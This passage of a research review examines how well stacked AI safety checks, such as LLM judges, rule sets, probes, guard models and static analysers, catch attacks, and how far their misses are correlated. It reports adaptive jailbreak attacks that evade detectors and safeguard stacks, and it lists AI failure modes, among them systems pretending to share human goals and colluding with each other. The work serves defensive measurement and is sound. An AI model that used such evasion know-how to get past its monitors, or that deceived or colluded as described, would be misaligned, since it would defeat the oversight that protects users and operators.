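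The models could often have disproved the false assurances but didn't check them. During audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim in a separate request, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances.

This suggested checking the claims first, then giving the auditor the notes along with a list of the claims that the code contradicts. On 300 new pairs, this raised the share of flaws that deepseek-chat caught under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. The rise for qwen-plus, from 78% to 84%, was not statistically significant. Changing the instructions to present assurances as claims to verify was less reliable. It raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on a second set, where the gain could have been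 chance.

True notes raised accuracy by only two percentage points, and the interval included zero. A pipeline that passes guarantees to an LLM may therefore gain little when they are right and lose a lot when they are wrong. With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed about 1.4 times as many flaws as with true notes. Multiplying separately measured miss rates would therefore understate the joint miss rate for flaws that the analyser wrongly reports as safe.

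An analyser that simply does not report a flaw seems less harmful. The accuracy of the two models tested did not change when the notes were true but covered only other operations in the function. But the functions were short enough for the models to read in full. In a large project, the notes might also influence which files the LLM opens. The experiment doesn't show how often real analysers give false guarantees, and it included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

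### Three ways to combine them

| Arrangement | Misses it can correct | Errors it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts, combined afterwards | Any flaw that one tool misses and the other catches | Both tools' false alarms |
| The LLM triages the analyser's alarms | None | All of the analyser's misses, plus real flaws that the LLM dismisses |
| The LLM supplies specifications to the analyser | Flaws missed because the analyser didn't recognise a function | The limits of the analyser's method, plus the LLM's mistakes about functions |

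Only the first arrangement is a stack. Each tool in it reaches its verdict without the other's, as a fair measurement also requires. OpenAI chose not to start its auditor, Codex Security, from an analyser's report. The report could narrow the search to places the analyser had already looked or pass on wrong assumptions about safeguards, and it would make it hard to tell what the LLM had found itself. OpenAI gives no measurements, but the false assurances in Liu and Gao's study support the concern about wrong assumptions. Their pilot study gives some support to the concern about a narrowed search. When they turned the notes into a checklist, deepseek-chat judged five or six of 30 pairs correctly instead of ten, because it called more functions safe after working through the list.

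Triage has a different purpose, which is to spare developers the false alarms. A flaw gets reported only if the analyser flags it and the LLM agrees, so:

share of flaws reported = (share the analyser flags) × (share of those that the LLM keeps)

CodeQL found 37 of the 265 known flaws, so someone triaging its alarms perfectly could have reported at most 14% of them. Claude Code, working separately from CodeQL, found 72%.

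Triage can also lose many of the real flaws that the analyser found. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, used a benchmark of 2,740 small Java programs, about half of them harmless. Between them, four analysers flagged 98% of the harmless programs. The best LLM agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, reduced this to 6%, but it also dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws (22%). For most kinds of injection flaw, which involve tracing data, it dismissed at most 2.4%, but it dismissed 77% of weak encryption flaws and 85% of weak hashing flaws, where it has to judge whether an algorithm is good enough.

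Removing more false alarms often meant losing more real flaws. On a sample of 50 CodeQL alarms from real Java projects, an agent running on GPT-5 identified 93% of the false alarms but dismissed 12 of the 18 real flaws it assessed. The same agent running on a DeepSeek model kept all 19 real flaws but identified only 39% of the false alarms. Results were much better in a third test, on recent C and C++ code, which removed 21 of 22 false alarms and lost one of 28 real flaws. In Liu and Gao's results, the models readily disputed alarms, which suggests that the main danger in triage is dismissing too many alarms rather than accepting too many.

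Some false alarms can be removed without an LLM. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) reports that adding common harmless patterns to CodeQL's queries removed 409 of 500 false alarms and kept seven of eight real flaws. Eight flaws are too few to show that this is safer than LLM triage, but the refined queries will always give the same result for the same code.

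In the third arrangement, the LLM supplies the knowledge of library functions that analysers lack. In IRIS, an LLM labels the sources and sinks in a project, CodeQL traces the paths between them, and the LLM then reviews the results. *Less Is More* (2026) cites a result in which IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 flaws and CodeQL alone found 27. In the tests by Li and colleagues, IRIS found 43 of 105 flaws with GPT-4 and 33 with GPT-5.4, while CodeQL found 17.

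Better labels can't fix weaknesses in the analysis itself. CodeQL missed 22 of the 50 memory leaks even with the perfect list. *ARQ* (2026) notes that tracing data from sources to sinks suits only some types of flaw and leaves out most of those in C and C++. *vEcho* (2026) adds that IRIS can only confirm paths that CodeQL has scanned. Wrong labels also cause false alarms. IRIS produced many by labelling `Map.put()`, an ordinary Java function for storing a value, as a sink. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) proposes checking the LLM's labels against facts about the program before the analyser uses them.

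A static analyser that uses LLM-written labels is no longer fully independent of an LLM auditor. If the same model labels the functions and audits the code, one misunderstanding of a function could make both checks miss the same flaw. A team that adopts such labels would need to measure the overlap in missed flaws again, because figures for the original analyser would no longer apply.

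## Choosing the next check: another model or another method

A team that runs one LLM judge and can add one more check could choose a second LLM judge or a conventional check such as a rule set. In Yang's test on agent actions, adding rules to stacks of three judges helped more than adding a fourth judge, but that result comes from one rule set and a handful of judges. Whether other teams should expect the same depends partly on how often LLMs make the same mistakes. Researchers have studied this with far more models, though mostly on quiz questions.

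### How alike LLMs are when they are wrong

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, across more than 350 models and two public leaderboards. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from Hugging Face's leaderboard. Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same one 33% of the time if they chose at random. They did so 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 13% by chance and 42% in practice.

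Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture were more alike in their errors, but so were more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates the similarity, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would tend to choose them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They extended error consistency, the version of kappa used for image classifiers, to account for which wrong answer each model favours and how strongly. They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly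 higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Goel and colleagues also found that LLM judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B gave its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B a score of 71% and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). If this also holds for commands, a judge that resembles the agent it reviews will tend to approve the agent's mistakes. A team choosing a second judge should therefore compare it with the agent as well as with the first judge.

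Most of the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had LLM judges pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. For five small open-weight models (ones anyone can download), which were right about two thirds of the time, the correlation was only 0.20. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the strong models' correlation, but Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty with the small models, which may be a poor guide to what is hard for the strong ones.

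Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, examined what such correlations do to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There were 1,000 items, each with labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. Kohli converted the average φ between the judges' errors into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

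effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average φ)

With an average φ of 0.39, the panel of nine judges was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The figure was 2.4 and 2.5 on two similar collections, and 2.0 on a test of preferences between responses. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel's majority vote every time.

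Effective votes measure how much a vote gains from extra judges, so they don't show how often every layer in a stack misses the same attack. But Kohli also reports that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Given the judges' individual error rates of 28% to 36%, all nine were wrong together about as often as 2.6 independent layers would be.

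Choosing a judge from another company may not help much. Kohli's three most strongly correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation (0.60) was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found only small differences between same-family and cross-family pairs among 15 models. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping, found a larger gap, probably because some of its same-family pairs were one model with two prompts. The table gives the average correlation between two models' errors.

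| Source | Same family or company | Different families or companies |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues, strong models only | 0.40 | 0.42 |

### What quiz results can show about security checks

The 60% figure from Kim and colleagues measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't apply to a check that can only allow or block, because an attack then has only one wrong verdict, and two judges that both miss it always agree. How well a stack works depends on how often both judges are wrong, which the error correlations in the table measure more directly. But those correlations come from quiz questions, which don't distinguish misses from false alarms, and two judges may share many of one and few of the other.

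Multiple-choice tests may also hide joint failures. A model that doesn't know the answer can still guess it, so among dozens of models at least one will usually be right. Chen gave a group of models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. There were ten questions that every model got wrong without the options, and none with them. A security judge that notices nothing suspicious will normally allow the input rather than guess, even though its verdict has only two options. Multiple-choice results may therefore understate how often several judges miss the same attack.

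Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. All 67 of Chen's models were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, about 2.5 times as many as a standard statistical model predicts from the pairwise correlations.

The most important limit of these studies is that they compared only language models. They give good reason to doubt that a second LLM will fail independently of the first, but they don't show that a conventional check would do better. Yang's rules and judges mostly missed different actions, but the misses of two npm scanners, GuardDog (rules) and IntelGuard (an LLM), overlapped far more than they would if they were independent.

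### When a second model helps

Combining models has improved detection in several studies. In *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five LLMs to recognise flawed functions in three public collections. Models with similar overall scores often disagreed about particular functions, and combining models generally improved the results. However, when flawed functions were much rarer than sound ones, boosting was the only one of the three standard methods that helped. Boosting trains each new model to concentrate on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, much as a second security check is meant to catch what the first misses.

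Another way to make models differ is to give them different views of the input. Grasso, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble*, trained small models on three representations of the same functions: the source code, a tree of its grammatical structure and a map of the order in which its steps can run. The best single model had an F1 score of 73%, and a combination reached 78%. Half of the functions were flawed, so the gain might differ in ordinary code, where flaws are rare. Still, the result suggests that a team adding a second LLM judge could give it information the first one lacks. For example, it could read a package's contents when the first sees only the command that installs it.

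Mixing models also seems to work better than asking one model repeatedly, provided the models are about equally good. Chen compared groups of three models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best single model. The mixed groups were more accurate in all 60 repetitions, by 2.7 percentage points on average.

When the models are not equally good, a weak one can look like an ideal partner simply because it makes so many mistakes of its own. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of strong models and those of small open-weight ones. Their averages imply roughly the following for someone who already has a strong judge:

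| Second judge | Right when the first is wrong | Wrong when the first is right |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model from another company | 52% | 6% |
| Small open-weight model | 57% | 33% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% |

The small model would correct slightly more of the first judge's mistakes than the strong model would, but even flipping a coin would correct half of them, because each comparison has only two possible answers. The strong model's advantage is that it seldom contradicts a correct verdict. In a security stack, many of the small model's extra mistakes would be false alarms.

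Some measures of diversity rise with this kind of noise. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) tested 30 models and calculated, for each pair, the share of questions that at least one model got wrong. Ranking groups of three models by this measure was almost the same as ranking them by inaccuracy, so someone who used it to find a diverse group would end up with an inaccurate one. In every group, some member was right on questions that the best member got wrong, but a majority vote beat the best member in only 10% of groups.

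Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, found that a monitor's skill mattered more than its lineage when 24 models judged backdoored code.

### Measuring what each candidate adds

For a team with one LLM judge, a conventional check that is competent on the team's own kind of input is the best candidate to try first. It won't always win, but the team can compare candidates in four steps:

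1. List the attacks that the present stack misses, using labels that don't come from any of the checks. With only ten attacks on the list, a result of seven catches against five could easily be chance.
2. Run each candidate on this list and count its catches. Run the present judge again as well, because an LLM may catch some of its own earlier misses just by answering differently the second time. A new judge should do clearly better than that.
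3. Run each candidate on harmless inputs that the present stack allows, and count how many it flags. A candidate that flags these as often as it flags the missed attacks is only guessing. For the others, weigh the catches against the cost of the new false alarms and any delay.
4. Repeat the comparison on attacks from an unfamiliar source, which nobody used to build, tune or choose the candidates. The winner of the first comparison may owe part of its lead to luck. When Kim picked each group's best model on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, the share of groups whose majority vote beat it rose from 10% to 19%.

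After adding a check, the team needs a new list of misses before it considers another.

### A worked example

Suppose the current judge misses 100 of 1,000 attacks and the team has three candidates for the next check. The numbers are invented, but the correlations for the second judge and the rule set are within the ranges Yang measured.

| Candidate | Miss rate alone | φ with the present judge | Present misses caught | New false alarms per 10,000 harmless inputs |
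|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second LLM judge | 8% | 0.58 | 45 of 100 | 80 |
| Rule set | 25% | 0.04 | 70 of 100 | 250 |
| List of known malicious addresses | 96% | 0 | 4 of 100 | 1 |

The rule set misses three times as many attacks as the second judge when each is tested alone, but it catches 25 more of the attacks that the current judge misses. Adding the rule set would lower the miss rate from 10% to 3%, while adding the second judge would lower it to 5.5%.

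The address list catches only 4% of attacks, whether or not the current judge misses them. It therefore adds almost nothing, even though it is completely independent of the judge.

Now suppose the team handles a million inputs a month, of which 1,000 are attacks. The second judge would stop 45 more attacks a month and raise about 8,000 new false alarms. The rule set would stop 70 more and raise about 25,000, and the address list would stop four more and raise about 100. The best choice depends on how many false alarms the team would accept to stop one more attack:

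| False alarms the team would accept per extra attack stopped | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 25 | None of the three |
| 25 to about 190 | Address list |
| About 190 to 680 | Second LLM judge |
| More than 680 | Rule set |

If attacks were half as common, these limits would double, because each candidate would raise about as many false alarms but stop half as many attacks. The candidates also differ in how much delay they add. If the second judge added two seconds to each input, users would wait more than 550 extra hours a month in total, unless both judges could run at the same time. Matching text against rules or a list takes almost no time.

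The last step could change the decision. Suppose the team collects 500 attacks on cloud services, an area that its rules don't cover, and the present judge misses 40 of them. The second judge catches 18 of those 40, and the rule set catches 12. With so few misses, the difference could be due to chance, but the rule set no longer has the clear lead it had before, much as happened on Yang's unfamiliar collection. If its agents do a lot of cloud work, the team could write more rules before deciding. It would then have to repeat the second step, because the new rules might catch only attacks that the present judge already stops, as Yang's extra cloud rules did.

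## When an attacker adapts to the checks

The correlations between rules and judges, scanners and source code tools came from fixed collections of inputs. A real attacker can try something else when a check stops the first attempt. Yang therefore calls the results for agent actions a statement about three collections and "not a worst-case statement".

### Why a correlation may not last

A joint miss rate is an average over one mix of attacks. In this invented example, a rule set and an LLM judge fail independently within each type of attack:

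| Type of attack | Share of the collection | Rules miss | Judge misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar danger in a reassuring context | 49.5% | 2% | 18% | 0.36% |
| Novel wording | 49.5% | 18% | 2% | 0.36% |
| Harm in a file that neither check reads | 1% | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Whole collection | 100% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 1.17% |

Each check misses 10.8% of the attacks, and both miss 1.17%, which is 10.8% times 10.8%, so φ is 0 and the pair counts as two multiplication-equivalent layers. A tester would correctly report that the two checks fail independently on this collection. But an attacker who finds the hidden-file attacks and sends only those gets past both checks 81% of the time. Those attacks barely affected φ because they were rare and the two checks tended to miss different attacks in the rest of the collection.

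An attacker who doesn't understand the types can draw attacks at random from this collection and will get one past both checks after about 86 attempts on average. The attacker can then reuse that one.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports attacks adapted to a single detector that had performed well on a fixed test set. The attacks succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful requests to one model and 94% to another, and the detector flagged none of them. A test set measures how well a detector ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones, but an attacker only needs to find harmful inputs that score below the threshold for flagging.

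### The attacker as a common cause

In engineering, a *common-cause failure* occurs when one event makes several protections fail at once, such as a flood that reaches both a pump and its backup. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, discuss a common objection to relying on redundancy for security, that someone who can defeat one defence will have no trouble defeating a second copy. Alotaibi and Ahmed summarise the argument by calling the attacker the common cause.

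How much an additional defence helps depends on the kind of attack. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, any one of which can keep the service running. Physically attacking all 13 sites, or guessing a separate, well-chosen password for each server, takes about 13 times the effort of attacking one. But if all 13 run software with the same hidden flaw, an attacker who has broken into one can break into the rest with almost no extra effort.

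Using different software would remove that shared flaw, but Littlewood and Strigini also describe a more deliberate approach, *tailored* diversity, in which the designer chooses each layer to be especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. In the example above, the designer would add a check that reads the hidden files.

For two intrusion detectors, Littlewood and Strigini use the covariance formula that Littlewood and Miller had applied to software, and weight each attack by how often it occurs. In reliability work, those weights describe the conditions a system happens to meet, but in security the mix of attacks is "under the control of attackers", so the covariance can change even if the detectors don't. They therefore recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack. The rows of the table above would still be correct if the attacker changed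 the mix, and the defender could take warning from the hidden-file row. But results by type don't cover an attacker who invents a new type or searches within one for the inputs most likely to pass.

Another way to account for an attacker is to measure the attacker's effort instead of the checks' miss rates. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) models a motor controller that sends its signals over three encrypted channels. Giving each channel its own key can greatly increase the number of guesses an attacker needs, but it doesn't make up for a serious weakness in the encryption.

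### Are two unlike checks harder to satisfy together?

The usual reply is that an attacker has to get the same input past every check, and that what gets past one check may trigger another. For example, an LLM judge might flag wording obscure enough to match no rule, while a rule might catch a plain command that looks routine to the judge. If so, getting past both could be much harder than getting past either one.

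*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) gives this reply some support. A detector that reads a model's internal activity caught every attack in an ordinary test, but only 48% when the attacker tuned inputs against it. The same inputs hardly affected a separate classifier that reads the text, whose detection rate fell from 62.5% to 60%.

The pair still became weaker, even though the attacker had ignored the text classifier. Before the tuning, the pair missed no attacks because one detector caught them all. Afterwards, it could have missed up to 40% of them. The experiment didn't include an attack on both detectors at once.

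*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested attacks on two classifiers from the same family. Attacks aimed at one classifier made the other fail too in only 2 of 28 cases, but attacks aimed at both got past both on 11 of 20 prompts. Twenty prompts is a small sample, and less similar classifiers might have held up better. Still, the result shows that a low rate of shared failures under separate attacks doesn't mean a joint attack will fail.

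*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports a larger test of a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model it protects. The test used about 7,000 saved exchanges from people's attempts to obtain dangerous information. The probe's scores were less correlated with those of a separate LLM-based classifier than the scores of two LLM-based classifiers were with each other. Combining the probe with one LLM-based classifier also stopped more of these attacks than combining two LLM-based classifiers.

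People then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking a complete system that used the probe and one classifier. They found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for an earlier system of two classifiers. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 serious weaknesses on average, and one or none about half the time, so the lower rate could easily be due to chance. The complete system also averages the two scores when it consults both checks, so it isn't a stack in which either check alone can block an input.

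### Three questions about the same safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed examined the problem most directly, by attacking seven safeguards separately and together. They distinguish three questions that earlier work had tended to merge:

| Question | What stays the same between safeguards |
|---|---|
| Can an attacker reach the same harmful goals past each safeguard? | The harmful request, but not its wording |
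| Do two safeguards fail on the same input? | The exact input |
| What gets through the assembled stack? | Nothing, because the attacker works against the whole stack |

An attacker who achieves the same goals against two safeguards may have needed a different wording for each, so the safeguards don't necessarily fail on the same input.

Results on shared inputs don't show what gets through the whole stack either. Even if two safeguards never miss the same prompt in a saved test set, an attacker who adapts to both may find a new prompt that passes both, as happened with the two similar classifiers. Safeguards may also behave differently in the stack than they do when tested separately, because some change what later ones receive.

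A result for the whole stack also doesn't show how much its safeguards' misses overlap. One strong safeguard may stop nearly everything while the others contribute nothing, and the stack would score just as well if the others all missed the same attacks.

### The seven safeguards and the baseline

The tests used 100 harmful requests and two chatbots, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, both released in 2023. Vicuna gives in to attacks much more readily, so most of the results come from it. The safeguards were:

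- a filter that blocks text the chatbot's own word probabilities mark as unlikely
- a statistic that detects unusual text without using a model
- a *guard model*, an LLM trained to classify requests and replies as safe or unsafe
- two probes that read the chatbot's internal activity, at an early and a middle stage of its processing
- an added instruction that encourages the chatbot to refuse
- an *aggregator*, which runs several altered copies of a request through the chatbot and returns a reply of the majority type.

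Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately, with an attacker that knew which one it faced. They made 300 attempts per safeguard across three repetitions. The attacker succeeded on 74% of attempts against unprotected Vicuna. The guard model lowered this to 3% and the aggregator to 65%, but the other five safeguards made no clear difference.

For the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model, φ between successful attacks ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. This doesn't by itself show that the safeguards share weaknesses, because two runs of the attack against Vicuna with no safeguard had an average φ of 0.62. Those runs were correlated because some requests are easier to get answered than others, and the attack tends to succeed on those each time.

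No pair clearly exceeded this baseline. Five were above it by at most 0.026, a small margin given that the three comparisons behind the baseline ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. The six pairs with the guard model had a φ of 0.11 or less, but mainly because the guard blocked nearly everything, which left few failures to compare.

The safeguards' failures are correlated, with a φ of about 0.6, but the experiment can't attribute that correlation to anything the safeguards have in common. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against unprotected Vicuna, the average φ for the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so request difficulty accounted for 71% of the association. The same adjustment removed only 34% on Llama 2, so the share explained by difficulty depends on the chatbot.

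An August version of the paper, under a different title, reported a φ of 0.30 to 0.75 for 15 pairs, using similar data. It concluded that safeguards that work in entirely different ways still fail on overlapping inputs. The current version withdraws that conclusion because the attacker had used different inputs for each safeguard. Yang's October paper still quotes the old range, which is not comparable with Yang's own correlations because those come from checks that read the same actions.

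### When safeguards receive the same prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran 800 of the attacker's final prompts through every safeguard on Vicuna. The guard model blocked 786 of them. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none, the text statistic blocked seven and the middle probe blocked 30. A high correlation between any two of the last four mostly means that both missed nearly every prompt.

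On Llama 2, the middle probe looked much better, blocking 514 of the 800 prompts. But nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so its results had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected chatbot. The text statistic blocked only 295 prompts, but more of them would have succeeded. Counting blocked prompts can therefore make a safeguard look useful when it adds almost nothing to the chatbot's own refusals.

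### What got through the assembled stack

A team that has tested each safeguard separately might estimate the stack's failure rate as the share of requests on which every safeguard failed. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with the results of attacking the assembled stack.

| Stack | Estimated from separate tests | Measured | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, Vicuna | 2% | 2% | 3% |
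| Six without the guard model, Vicuna | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter + text statistic, Vicuna | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes, Vicuna | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe + refusal instruction, Vicuna | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Text statistic + aggregator, Vicuna | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| Six without the guard model, Llama 2 | 1% | 6% | 5% |

The estimate from the separate tests was too optimistic in every case except the full stack, where the guard model stopped so many attacks that there was little to compare. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. Combining the six safeguards lowered the attack success rate from 65% for the best single safeguard to 57%, less than half the drop estimated from the separate tests. Multiplying the six separate success rates would have given a far worse estimate, about 14%.

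Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to the way safeguards affect one another when combined. For the pairs of safeguards, random variation between attack runs seems at least as important. Two runs against unprotected Vicuna, each with a 74% success rate and a φ of 0.62 between them, would both succeed on about 67% of requests. The same estimate would therefore show attack success falling from 74% to 67% even if both safeguards did nothing. The estimate for the two probes, which blocked almost nothing, was also 67%. Whatever the cause, testing safeguards separately underestimated attack success, and attacking the assembled stack avoided this error.

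Harmless requests provide better evidence that safeguards affect one another, because no attacker adds chance to the results. When the seven safeguards were tested separately on 100 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, the chatbot left 60 unanswered under at least one safeguard. With the safeguards combined, it left 83 unanswered, including 23 that no single safeguard had caused it to refuse. On a different set of 400 harmless requests, the chatbot with the combined safeguards answered only two.

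The August version had found the opposite for six safeguards without the guard model. The separate tests predicted that 19% of attacks would get through, and none did. The August version used different thresholds, so the two results don't conflict directly. But the reversal shows why a failed search is weak evidence that no successful attack exists. On Llama 2, the full stack stopped all 300 attempts, and Alotaibi and Ahmed report only that they found no successful attack within their search budget.

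### A second kind of attack

The guard model, which had seemed to be the only safeguard worth keeping, did much worse when Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the tests on Vicuna with another kind of attack. The new attack succeeded on 22% of attempts against the unprotected chatbot, compared with 74% for the original attack, partly because it had about one thirtieth of the search budget. But its success rate against the guard model was 19%, compared with 3% for the original.

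| | Original attack | Second attack | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected Vicuna | 74% | 22% | 76% |
| With the guard model | 3% | 19% | 21% |

The last column counts the attempts on which at least one of the two attacks succeeded. The guard model still gives substantial protection against an attacker who can use both, but it lets through about seven times as many attacks as it did in the original test. A bigger search budget can't explain the increase, because the more successful attack had the smaller budget.

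The correlations were lower under the second attack but supported the same conclusion. Only one of the 15 pairs without the guard model exceeded that attack's baseline φ of 0.30, by 0.03. Anyone reporting the strength or diversity of safeguards therefore needs to name the attacker and the protected model. Alotaibi and Ahmed advise treating an estimate from a weak attacker as an upper limit on how diverse the safeguards are.

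### How far this applies to rules and LLM judges

Both chatbots are small and several years old, and most of the seven safeguards depend on the chatbot they protect. A rule set and an LLM judge that check an agent's commands needn't share a model, so they may have fewer shared weaknesses for an attacker to exploit. The tests also covered only single requests to a chatbot, not agent actions.

If a safeguard stops nearly everything, too few failures remain to calculate a useful correlation. Comparing pairs of safeguards therefore works best when they are weak, and a team with strong ones may have to rely on attacking the whole stack.

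On Yang's lenient count, the rules and Opus together missed 1.3% of harmful actions, and Opus alone missed 10.5%. Yang points out that anyone familiar with the rules could word a harmful action to avoid them all. If attackers worded every harmful action that way and Opus's verdicts stayed the same, the pair would miss 10.5%. The miss rate could rise further, because the attacker also controls the text that Opus reads.

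But rewording an action to avoid the rules might also make the judge more likely to flag it, which would keep the joint miss rate lower. Testing this would require attacking the rules alone, the judge alone and both together, with the same search budget each time, then checking that each action that got through still caused the intended harm.

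## Writing a claim about the whole defence

People who summarise test results in a safety document often claim more than the tests measured. Many organisations describe their protections as *defence in depth*, meaning several layers, so that one can stop what another lets through. The phrase can stand for two claims. The weaker is that a second layer will catch some of the attacks the first misses, which is true unless it misses all of them too. The stronger is that multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the miss rate of the whole defence, which requires the layers' misses to be independent.

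### What organisations mean by independent layers

The International AI Safety Report (2026), a review of research for policymakers, describes defence in depth as "layers of independent safeguards". It gives the example of infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing all fail sometimes but together reduce the risk substantially. For an AI system, the layers might include a model trained to refuse harmful requests, filters on its inputs and outputs, and controls outside the system, such as restrictions on materials for biological weapons. The report doesn't calculate how much protection these layers give together, and it says a key challenge for policymakers is the limited evidence on how well safeguards work in real use.

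Developers use similar language. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), they are adopting defence in depth to limit the effect of individual safeguard failures. Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that Google DeepMind appeals to the idea in its plans against misuse and that OpenAI lists it as a core safety principle.

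The International Atomic Energy Agency's design standard, *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, sets out five levels of defence, from preventing faults to responding to a release of radiation. It requires the levels to be "independent as far as is practicable", so that the failure of one doesn't make the others less effective. Designers must also protect equipment against hazards such as fires and floods that could disable several items at once.

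This is independence of operation, which is different from statistical independence. A rule set and an LLM judge can run on separate computers, so that one keeps working when the other breaks, and still both miss a harmful package because neither reads the package's code. Separating the layers removes some causes of joint failure, but it doesn't ensure that their joint miss rate equals the product of their individual miss rates. The phrase "as far as is practicable" also implies that complete separation may be impossible.

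Protecting a nuclear plant from intruders is a closer parallel to a security stack, but engineers have less guidance for it. Gregoire points out in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* that the barriers around a plant are not independent, because they only detect or delay an intruder and someone still has to respond. Checks that return "review" have the same weakness. If two of them send their warnings to the same reviewer and that reviewer does not respond, both fail, even if they use different methods.

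It is often enough to claim that the defence doesn't rely exclusively on any one layer. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) quotes the US nuclear regulator, which asks for independent layers so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". An organisation can meet that aim without knowing the joint miss rate, provided it doesn't publish one calculated by multiplying the layers' individual miss rates.

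### Ten layers and one in ten billion

Dung and Mai show how much the stronger argument depends on independence. Suppose ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, and harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of harm is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the probability is 10%, which is worse than using a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

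No practical test could confirm the lower figure. By the 3/n rule for events that haven't happened yet, confirming it would take 30 billion trials without a joint failure. Anyone who quotes such a number therefore relies almost entirely on the assumption of independence.

Dung and Mai apply this to alignment techniques, which are ways of building or training AI systems so that they don't cause harm. They can't measure joint failures, because the failures that concern them are catastrophes caused by future systems. Instead, they list seven *failure modes*, or conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing, and judge which ones apply to each of seven techniques. The conditions are:

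- developers are unwilling to pay for the technique or accept weaker performance
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps
- systems learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals
- AI systems collude with each other
- training on a narrow task causes harmful behaviour in many other areas
- judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it
- systems apply what they learned in safety training in dangerous ways.

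| Technique | How it works | Failure modes that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's outputs, and training favours the highly rated ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI rates the outputs using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposing sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
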